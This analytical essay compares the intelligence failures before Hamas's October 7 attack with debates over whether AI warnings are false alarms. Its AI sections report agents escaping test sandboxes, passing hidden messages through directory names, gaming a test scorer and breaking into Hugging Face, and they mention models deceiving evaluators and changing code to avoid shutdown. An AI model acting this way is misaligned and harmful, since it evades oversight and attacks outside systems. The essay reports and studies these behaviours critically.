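The army had assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", according to a summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Some evidence supported this, since Hamas had suffered heavy losses in earlier fighting and had stayed out when Israel fought another Gaza group, Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. Hamas also encouraged the belief by using lines it knew Israel was monitoring to talk about avoiding war.

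In *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (2024), Wirtz argues that Israeli analysts had judged the military balance correctly, because Hamas couldn't have beaten a prepared army, but they didn't ask what it could do to an unprepared one. He applies a paradox from Michael Handel, the scholar of the 1973 surprise: the riskier an attack looks, the less the victim expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. The analysts' reasoning was also circular. They dismissed the warnings because they thought Hamas couldn't do great damage, but that belief depended on Israel having warning.

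The Shin Bet maintains that it never thought Hamas was deterred. Kubovich and Lis (2025) report in *Qatari cash to Hamas key to Oct. 7 attack preparation* that, a month before the attack, the agency recommended killing Hamas leaders. Associates of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reply that the agency's director told him on 3 October that Hamas wanted to avoid conflict. Each side is defending its record, but the Shin Bet's own timeline shows that at 1 a.m. on 7 October it still judged that Hamas didn't want an escalation.

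The devil's-advocate unit did its job. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, its head argued four times between 21 and 27 September that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, twice in writing to all the senior decision-makers and twice at intelligence meetings. He reasoned that Hamas felt threatened by progress towards relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia and by the recovery of its rival, the Palestinian Authority. This argument about motives was good, but as reported it gave no date and didn't describe an invasion, so a general who accepted it would still not have known what to do.

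Other official sceptics agreed with the prevailing view, which shows that appointing people to question an assumption doesn't ensure they will reject it when it is wrong. That autumn the army asked "red teams", groups assigned to question assumptions, to re-examine the belief that Hamas was deterred. At the end of September they reported that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically and wasn't seeking escalation, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*.

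### The captured plan and the warnings from below

Israel obtained an early version of Hamas's attack plan in 2018 and a more detailed one in the spring of 2022. Under the plan, which the Israeli army called "Jericho Wall", Hamas would overrun the Gaza Division, the force guarding the border, and attack Israeli bases and communities. Most senior officers took it as a guide to the forces Hamas hoped to build. Southern Command's own worst-case scenario involved only several dozen attackers.

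Some officers who read the 2022 version of Hamas's plan didn't know about the earlier one, so they couldn't see that Hamas had been developing the idea for years. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in October 2023, had previously led military intelligence and Southern Command. He said he first heard of the plan after the war began.

A sergeant in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, compared the plan with Hamas's exercises and concluded that Hamas was rehearsing it. Israeli reports call her V. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer dismissed her scenario as "imaginary" and the exercises as showmanship. In an e-mail quoted by the research institute IDA, V. compared her message to "a blowing of the shofar", the ram's horn blown in the Bible to warn of an approaching army. According to the Jerusalem Post, however, she didn't report a sudden threat, and she and the officer agreed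 to keep discussing the question.

V. suffered partly from a cry-wolf effect. The Jerusalem Post reports that colleagues thought her overly dramatic because she had been warning of an invasion since 2022 and none had come. But she had never said when it would happen, so the quiet months were only weak evidence against her warning. She was also junior, and worked in a unit that mainly collected intelligence rather than interpreting it. Her superiors might have ignored even her first warning for those reasons.

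The women who watched the border cameras also reported unusual activity. One testified that three times a day, about 30 trucks carrying armed men drove along the border, 300 metres from the fence, and stopped at every position. A source told Ilnai that Hamas had begun with one truck, then sent ten and eventually 30, and that everyone had grown used to it.

The reform of the field units therefore failed. The army had expected division officers to challenge headquarters, but the division's intelligence officer was the one who rejected the challenge. He and his counterpart at Southern Command had risen through military intelligence. About 98 per cent of the intelligence reports reaching the command came from Unit 8200, so the command had little independent evidence to contradict anyone.

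Estimates from several agencies are much less useful when the agencies share sources. Suppose each of three agencies has a 30 per cent chance of missing an attack. All three will miss about 3 per cent of attacks if their mistakes are independent, but could miss nearly 30 per cent if they rely on the same sources and assumptions.

### The alarm of April 2023

After the attack, the army learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had come close to invading in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023. Military intelligence hadn't realized how close Hamas was, but it had warned of danger in April 2023. When nothing happened, officials saw the warning as a false alarm and a waste of resources. According to The Jerusalem Post, members of Unit 8200 and other intelligence officers later said this was one reason they did not take the threat of invasion seriously.

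This is direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect, although people explaining a disaster have a motive to offer excuses. The warning wasn't false either, as two news accounts agree that Hamas had meant to attack but differ on why it held off. DT Next's *Hamas onslaught was originally planned for April 5* relays a television report, based on unnamed soldiers, that Hamas cancelled because Israel had raised its alert. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, drawing on the army's inquiries, that Hamas postponed the attack to improve its assault force's readiness. The second account is probably better supported.

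Israel hadn't yet captured the documents in May 2023, but a review that month could still have recorded that nobody knew why the attack hadn't come and that Hamas might have postponed it.

Brigadier General Avi Rosenfeld, who commanded the Gaza Division, had also responded to an alarm that year. He set ambushes with two special forces units and sent up helicopters and drones, but no attack came. A few months later, on the night of 6–7 October, he didn't raise the alert. Ilnai thinks he may have been relying on reassurance from military intelligence and the Shin Bet. This change fits a cry-wolf effect, but Rosenfeld isn't known to have mentioned the earlier alarm, and he may have had different evidence in October.

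### The SIM cards

The Shin Bet had secretly planted Israeli SIM cards in Gaza and could see when members of Hamas's assault force, the Nukhba, switched them on. About 45 came on between the evening of 5 October and the early hours of the 7th. The agency's inquiry noted that 38 had come on during the Jewish holidays in the autumn of 2022 and 37 during Ramadan in the spring of 2023. These later figures show only a modest rise, although Ilnai wrote in 2024 that far more cards than usual came on before the attack. JNS's *How Israel's brightest minds failed to sound the alarm* mentions another activation at Passover in 2022. No attack followed any of these earlier activations, and Israeli intelligence took them for drills.

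Officials gave this history as a reason for waiting. On the evening of 6 October, intelligence officers reassured commanders that the same thing had happened many times before, according to a timeline in The Jerusalem Post. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that Shin Bet agents dismissed the activations because a similar number of cards had been activated a year earlier. The army's inquiry counted at least five warning signs that night, including suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket units. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports the inquiry's main finding that officials explained away each sign mostly by pointing to similar incidents in the past.

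Three activations without an attack should not have reassured them much, because even if one activation in five led to an attack, three in a row would pass without one about half the time.

The known activations also roughly coincided with the three times Hamas nearly invaded. If Hamas switched the cards on while preparing to invade, Israeli analysts had mistaken signs of postponed attacks for drills. The timing doesn't prove this, but it makes the record of "drills" much less reassuring.

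This isn't quite a cry-wolf effect, which requires the response to weaken. Nothing suggests that the army reacted more strongly to the first activation than to the last. Analysts may have judged the activations harmless from the start because they already believed that Hamas was deterred.

### The list of indicators

Southern Command had decided in advance what sign to look for before a raid. It expected the Nukhba to go down into tunnels near the border, which would make their phone signals disappear. When the command's intelligence officer asked about the phones that night, Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet told him they were still visible and their owners were following their usual routines. He told his commander that Hamas was on higher alert but that he didn't understand why.

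Most of the attackers didn't know that they would attack until they received the order at about four in the morning. They then crossed the border above ground, so nothing would have made their phone signals disappear. Zitun's account, however, lists militants disappearing into tunnels among that night's signs. If Ilnai is right, the phones would have looked the same before a drill as before the real attack, and an analysis of competing hypotheses could have shown that they were weak evidence for either. Egypt had similarly kept most of its soldiers unaware of the coming attack in 1973.

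Predicting a mistake in general terms didn't help either. In July 2022 Major General Yaron Finkelman, then a brigadier general at headquarters, concluded that Hamas might achieve surprise if Israel mistook its preparations for a response to an Israeli threat, or if Hamas disguised them as a drill. By October 2023 he was in charge of Southern Command, and at three in the morning on 7 October he reportedly accepted both explanations for Hamas's activity. Two weeks before the attack, the head of Unit 8200 had written to his staff that the error of 1973 could recur, according to Bar's *7 October* (2024). Neither man had specified what should trigger an alert.

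### The consultations that night

At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet warned other security bodies that the signs could point to an attack, but gave neither its scale nor its time. Halevi's staff woke him at 3:20 because he had been angry when they let him sleep through a vague report a few weeks earlier. The report concerned a plan by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, to kill the former defence minister Moshe Ya'alon, and a bomb had then gone off on Ya'alon's cycling route. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) bases its account of the night largely on unnamed officers and material from the inquiries.

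Halevi wrote himself a note: "Do not think this is nothing." During a call that began at 3:30, Finkelman told him that everyone thought the chance of an attack in the coming hours was very low, almost zero. Halevi approved an extra drone and asked for a force at Zikim Beach, another at the mouth of a Hamas tunnel, and further reinforcements at Finkelman's discretion. He told Finkelman to be ready in the morning.

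These measures were graded, but they were meant for a small raid, and subordinates failed to carry out most of them. Nobody sent a force to the tunnel. Finkelman found that a squad was already due at the beach that morning, so he sent no more soldiers there, though Rosenfeld arranged for a small boat. Hamas killed 19 people at Zikim. Rosenfeld told his brigade commanders to keep their patrols away from the fence, which would have protected them from a roadside bomb, and the Shin Bet sent a team south to stop a possible kidnapping. The division had 671 soldiers on duty for the holiday, and nobody raised their alert before about 5,000 attackers crossed the border. The army's inquiries found no discussion of calling up reserves.

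The officers mostly told people to avoid visible preparations, which they feared would reveal to Hamas that Israel was monitoring the SIM cards. The Shin Bet in particular also warned of "miscalculation", meaning that Hamas might mistake Israeli precautions for an attack. A senior officer telephoned the air force at 3:30 a.m. and told his contact to avoid anything conspicuous. The contact went back to sleep until the sirens woke him at 6:30. As with Stalin in June 1941, trying not to provoke the enemy was useless because the enemy had already decided to attack.

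Israel had good reason to protect its sources, because the SIM cards had taken years of work and it had few other sources in Gaza. But the Agranat Commission had criticized Zeira for keeping his listening devices off, writing that "the existence of the sources is not an end in itself". Ilnai found that the army still had no written doctrine on when to risk a source. The army's inquiry concluded that the army could have improved readiness that night without exposing any sources. Soldiers could probably have been awake and armed inside their bases at dawn without anyone in Gaza noticing.

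Judging by the known record, such a rule would probably have placed little burden on the troops. Standing guard at dawn for a few days whenever dozens of SIM cards came on would have meant about four alerts in 18 months, or more if there were other activations. A few hundred soldiers on guard might not have stopped 5,000 attackers, but they would have been harder to surprise than soldiers asleep in their beds.

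### Whether reform can prevent the next surprise

Betts objected that every cure for surprise has a drawback. Leaders learn to ignore routine dissent, more sources bring more noise, and greater sensitivity brings more false alarms. Israel's experience supports him on all three points. Senior officials received two written objections from the devil's-advocate unit in one week and didn't change course. Southern Command's analysts had satellite images, intercepts and other intelligence, and some of them described V.'s reports as one item in a vast collection. The army was sensitive enough to issue a warning in April 2023, but then treated that warning as a reason to doubt the next one.

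Dahl argues that precise warnings and receptive leaders do prevent attacks, and many foiled plots support his argument. The bomb meant for Ya'alon also gives it some support, although that warning was far from precise. The Shin Bet sent guards and told Ya'alon to stay indoors. This took little effort, since protecting one man from a flimsy threat is much easier than defending a border.

A case from March 2023 fits Dahl's argument less well, because Israel had a fairly precise warning and a receptive leader but still failed to act in time. A sensitive source reported that two Hezbollah men were about to cross from Lebanon, and Halevi went north to supervise the response himself. He delayed the ambushes until dark to hide what Israel knew, and one man crossed just before soldiers took up their positions. Northern Command was also slow to set up the roadblocks Halevi had ordered. The next morning,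 the man rode a scooter to Megiddo Junction and set off a bomb that seriously wounded someone.

Dahl could reasonably answer that Israel had no precise warning on 7 October. One army inquiry found that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. But a committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman reviewed the inquiries and concluded in November 2025 that Israel's intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". JNS's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* quotes the committee's official summary.

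Turgeman's conclusion is more convincing. The captured plan described the scale of an attack but gave no date, and the SIM cards suggested only a date. Together they would have justified at least a minor precaution. Halevi knew about the SIM cards on the night but had never heard of the plan. The army's own investigators thought that one person with all the information would probably have ordered an alert.

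The army is now expanding its devil's-advocate unit to the size of a brigade, and the unit will question nearly all the work of the army's analysts and of Unit 8200. The army's investigators don't expect this to be enough. They also recommend creating a post responsible only for warning of war, and keeping specialists in their jobs longer so that whoever reads a captured plan remembers the previous version.

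## Which AI warnings have been false alarms

A warning is a false alarm only if the threat never existed. Most AI warnings concern what a model could do, or could help someone do, so a warning about a particular model is false if the model lacked the ability. People who doubt AI warnings often say that earlier ones came to nothing, but the absence of harm doesn't show that a model lacked the ability. Perhaps nobody tried to misuse it, or a precaution stopped them.

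### GPT-2 and the letter of 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) said the company was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI published a version 8 per cent of the size, and in May one about a quarter of the size. By then it was calling the plan a "staged release", according to MIT Technology Review. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits. In August OpenAI said it might still change its plan to release the full model if people used the half-size version maliciously.

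OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, and it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, though a mild one. The lack of apparent misuse before November is weak evidence against OpenAI's warning, because access to the model was still partly restricted. The lack of apparent misuse afterwards is stronger evidence, because anyone could then download the full model. OpenAI had worried about people misusing generated text, but many who cite the case now remember a much more dramatic claim.

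In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The companies carried on and no catastrophe followed. But the letter asked for a precaution and didn't predict a disaster by any date. Three years without a catastrophe are little evidence against the view that a small chance of human extinction justified a pause, and they don't support that view either. It is hard to learn anything from the letter because its warning was too vague to be proved wrong.

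### Precautionary ratings and Mythos

OpenAI rates its new models for dangerous abilities, and a "High" rating means that a model could make existing ways of doing severe harm much easier. In July 2025 it gave a model this rating in biology as a precaution. The company had no proof that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it couldn't rule this out, so it added safeguards.

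In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a trial that tested whether AI helped 153 novices do laboratory work in biology. They found no significant difference on the main outcome. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a fair test of a rating from July 2025 but a poor guide to what later models can do. It also avoids the problem of averted threats, because the researchers measured whether AI helped, not whether anyone attacked.

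The trial was fairly small, however. If 20 per cent of novices would succeed without AI and 30 per cent with it, a trial with about 76 people in each group would detect that difference only about three times in ten. The result is good evidence that AI did not greatly help novices with the tasks they attempted, but much weaker evidence against a modest benefit.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, its first "High" rating for hacking, again as a precaution. In April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declined to release a model called Mythos to the public. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* notes that no major developer had called a model too dangerous to release since GPT-2. Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, and Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access so they could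 fix such flaws first.

Anthropic later released the model with added restrictions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, took this as proof that Anthropic had fooled journalists. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he writes that the company "tacked some guardrails on, and pushed it out the door". But Anthropic could consistently have thought the model was dangerous without restrictions and acceptable with them. If its partners fixed flaws that criminals would otherwise have found with Mythos, they averted the threat. To show that, Anthropic would need to publish how many of the flaws its partners had fixed before the release, and how many of the remaining flaws attackers later exploited.

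### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each task went to an agent, a model that can run commands. The agents worked inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and weren't supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. But they could all install software through the same internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used that service as a message board by encoding messages in directory names.

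OpenAI let outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.

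METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that served as proof of a successful hack. Many of the tasks on the board were impossible, but within hours agents had worked out how to generate the flags without hacking. Some had also read a paper about the test, which described a scorer that checked how an agent got its flag. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

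Agents reached the internet through flaws in the software service. On 10 July, one collected 14 Hugging Face login credentials that users had left publicly exposed. The next day, agents used two previously unknown flaws to take secrets from Hugging Face's servers and run commands on them. OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July, after agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network.

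Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first message on the software service on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. When agents' heavy activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who responded didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The warning failed between analysis and decision because it didn't reach the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone had grown tired of false alarms.

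The break-in supports the February warning about hacking, but only indirectly. According to Redwood Research, whose researcher worked on the investigation with METR, an unreleased research model did most of the damage and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Neither was GPT-5.3-Codex, the model OpenAI had rated in February. The incident shows that models had dangerous hacking abilities by July, but not whether GPT-5.3-Codex had them five months earlier.

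There have been other cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. On 1 September OpenAI gave its next model, GPT-6 Astra, its first "Critical" rating for hacking and restricted access to the model's full abilities.

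### Misaligned aims or a badly built test

Several security experts think misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers or users don't want, is the wrong lesson to draw from the Hugging Face incident. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told a programme featured by the institute that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented it. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, blames the people who built a test that rewarded reaching an objective and then relaxed the security controls. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes another researcher as saying that "the front door was left open" in some of the other accounts the agents reached.

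OpenAI's evidence partly supports them. The company hadn't applied the protections it uses for customers, and it later found that its customer set-up made models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Monitoring software that reads the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests.

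But a bad test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, and then continued. Others refused to take part under the same conditions. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, so some of the behaviour came from training.

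A hundredfold reduction may also be too small. Suppose one unprotected agent in 20 would attack infrastructure, and the protections cut that to one in 2,000. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and in a group of 20,000, about ten would still attack. Even a few could matter, because at Hugging Face a single agent set up the message board that hundreds of others joined.

Both explanations are probably right. Either way, the incident is a valid warning that agents can attack outside systems without anyone telling them to. The dispute matters more for deciding what to do next. Competent engineers can fix the problem if it lay only in the test, but if training also produces such behaviour, some of it may appear in well-built systems too.

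### The charge that the warnings were wrong

At a conference in December 2024, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because AI systems kept coming out without ending the world. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a campaign against AI's harms, Jones (2026) lists warnings about lost jobs, imminent risks and loss of control, and concludes that "None of that has come to pass."

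Only one of the cases above supports this charge fairly well. None of the warnings included a date or a numerical probability, so several of them are impossible to judge right or wrong.

| Warning | Precaution | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Staged release over nine months | Probably false |
| Pause letter, 2023 | None, since companies kept training | Too vague to judge |
| "High" in biology, 2025 | Extra safeguards | Unsettled, with some evidence against it |
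| "High" in hacking, February 2026 | Extra safeguards | Borne out by later models, unproven for the one rated |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Limited access, then restrictions | Possibly averted |
| "Critical" in hacking, September 2026 | Limited access | Unsettled |

At least one fear on Jones's list had already come true on a small scale when he wrote in October. Three months earlier, OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents for several days. Jones also cites Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Elon Musk's claim that people would walk on Mars within ten years. These are reasons to distrust technology executives' forecasts in general, but they aren't false alarms because they were promises rather than warnings.

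Some other warnings that critics count as failures were about AI systems that had not been built yet. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on AI, thought machines might become smarter than people in five to 20 years, a forecast that can't be called wrong before 2043.

Safety advocates have still made mistakes that invite the charge of crying wolf. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that level, and it caused no known disaster. People who hear several such proposals may reasonably conclude that the people making them see danger everywhere, even though a proposal to regulate isn't a prediction.

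### The charge of self-interest

Critics also say that companies warn about AI because the warnings help sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the technology is. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it publicized the dangers of Mythos. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the limits on Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon released a security tool and restricted access to that too, according to Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping*.

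Other critics think such warnings distract from present harms. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, considers the industry's effect on the environment a greater threat. The science writer Philip Ball complains in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists defer to AI developers and neglect other experts.

A company that stands to gain from a warning can still be right, but its warning is weaker evidence. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous. If its maker would announce a danger 90 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't, an announcement should raise your estimate to 69 per cent. If that 10 per cent were 60 per cent, because fear helps sales, an announcement should raise your estimate only to 27 per cent.

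Evidence that the company doesn't control is therefore especially valuable. After the Hugging Face break-in, some people accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins wrote that if he had committed a felony, lawyers, not marketers, would have written his press release, according to Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, as Alderson notes in *The first known runaway AI agent*. So OpenAI is very unlikely to have invented the attack, though it could still have used a real one to look powerful and responsible.

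METR's investigation helps too, but it wasn't fully independent. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information. The investigators also admitted that while drafting, they had considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders.

### Warnings that are not yet due

The warnings became more urgent and specific in the autumn of 2026. In November, METR reported that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited the report when it moved its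 predictions forward by five months, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026).

| Who and when | Claim | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation board member, autumn 2026 | "Reasonable chance" of a disaster that kills very many people, or of a government's overthrow, in six months | May 2027 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, then at Microsoft, February 2026 | AI could automate all professional tasks within 18 months | August 2027 |
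| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | "Very worried" that humanity might lose control of its future in three to 12 months | November 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 | December 2027 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, January 2026 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | January 2031 |
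| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher, September 2026 | More than a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade | September 2036 |

Mother Jones stresses that Christiano's view is an outlier, and that even most people who fear such disasters think they are more likely years than months away. But more than two dozen sources told Axios in November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer thought their companies could safely release their most capable models, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On 30 November both companies called for limits on AI development, and Anthropic put off training its next model, Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports.

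Only two of the claims in the table include a numerical probability, and the AI Futures Project's will be easier to score. If you start out equally confident in its forecast, taken as 50 per cent, and a sceptic's 5 per cent, and AI still can't automate all white-collar work at the end of 2027, your confidence in the project's forecast should fall from a half to about a third. The project would have lost some credibility, but it would be too early to dismiss it.

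Hubinger's warning is harder to judge. If the risk were spread evenly over the decade, it would be only about 1 per cent a year, so a year without extinction would be almost no evidence either way. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to record that he was right. A record of extinction warnings can therefore contain only failures and warnings that are still open, however good the forecasters are. It is fairer to judge them on smaller events they predict along the way, such as further break-ins by AI agents.

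## How earlier alarms and fixed assumptions could delay action on AI

A smaller event can warn of a disaster only if people interpret it as a warning. Many people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", a limited accident that would persuade governments to act before a worse one. But when AI agents break into a company's servers, people see only the break-in, and each of them has to decide whether something worse could follow.

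Suppose two officials both think there is a 20 per cent chance that people could lose control of advanced AI. One thinks a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is four times as likely if that danger is real, so she raises her estimate to 50 per cent. The other thinks careless engineering would produce such break-ins whether or not the danger is real, so his estimate stays at 20 per cent. They agree on every fact of the case, and a larger break-in won't bring their estimates closer unless careless engineering couldn't explain it.

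### Explanations that absorb the evidence

The closest AI counterpart to Israel's conception is the assumption that AI systems get out of control only when engineers make mistakes. OpenAI blamed a configuration error when a model reached the internet in September 2026, and Anthropic had earlier blamed misconfigured tests for its models' three break-ins. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili says models in research settings have deceived evaluators and changed code to avoid shutdown. People often dismiss similar behaviour in commercial products as "glitches". *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes tracking such signs and reporting them to policymakers.

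The engineers' explanations may all be correct. But a model can hardly escape from a container that has no faults, so finding a fault after each escape isn't evidence for or against the assumption. It would be more informative if an agent broke out of a well-built environment without anyone asking it to.

So far, the evidence that agents may attack without instructions and the evidence that they can escape strong defences come from separate events. In July, agents in a weakly secured environment attacked Hugging Face without being told to. In September, OpenAI strengthened its defences and told teams of agents to try to get out. They found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*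 lists escapes from hardened virtual machines among the findings. Officials who rely on the "engineering mistake" explanation could write down now what they would conclude if agents broke out of a strongly defended environment and attacked without being told to.

### Lost trust, habituation and blame

Critics who say that AI warnings have not come true have lost some trust in the people who issue them. Most also suspect the companies' motives, so it is hard to tell how much of the distrust comes from earlier alarms.

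By the autumn some people distrusted the precautions too. When OpenAI announced its September pause, experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that the company would really give its competitors time, and thought publicity might be part of the reason. A pause ought to be more convincing than a statement because the company gives something up, but outsiders can't easily check what has stopped. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) points out that OpenAI released a new model rated "critical" for hacking four days after announcing the pause.

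There is less evidence of habituation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and later notices may well have caused less alarm than the first. But to show habituation, someone would have to compare how quickly people responded to early and late notices of similar seriousness.

Habituation could also develop inside the companies. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), software monitors the most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. If it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue when an escape would be very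 harmful. But a team that has cleared 200 false alarms may accept weaker proof for the next one, even if the rule hasn't changed.

The same rule should reduce the fear of blame, because an engineer who stops an expensive training run can say that the rule required it. Executives are less protected. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, and 11 days later it announced that it was delaying its next model. If a rival overtakes it, shareholders can blame its executives. So far there is no public sign that anyone at either company has lost influence by ordering a pause.

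### The pauses of 2026

| Who and when | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" for hacking |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Work on alignment and security |
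| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | Stronger safeguards, with no incident behind the delay |

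The second row comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the fourth from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes the last row. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns its basic abilities from a large body of data.

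No one has published the full cost of any of these pauses. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that outside experts estimated OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in, a figure that excludes the lost time. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), much of the research on Astra and hacking also stayed on hold until it could meet tougher security requirements.

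Some of the expense, such as monitoring, is permanent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored.

After a false alarm, people usually complain that the precaution was unnecessary, but most of the criticism of these pauses was that they were too short, too narrow or insincere. One reason may be that OpenAI used its September pause to look for weaknesses and found some. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the weaknesses included a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web programs use. A company can use a pause to test whether its systems were as exposed as it feared, whereas a country learns little from mobilizing about whether the enemy meant to attack.

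Finding flaws does not prove that the pause averted anything, because a thorough search of any large computer system will turn some up, and OpenAI had told its agents to look for them. To estimate the pause's benefit, the company would need to know how often agents in ordinary training would have found and used the same flaws.

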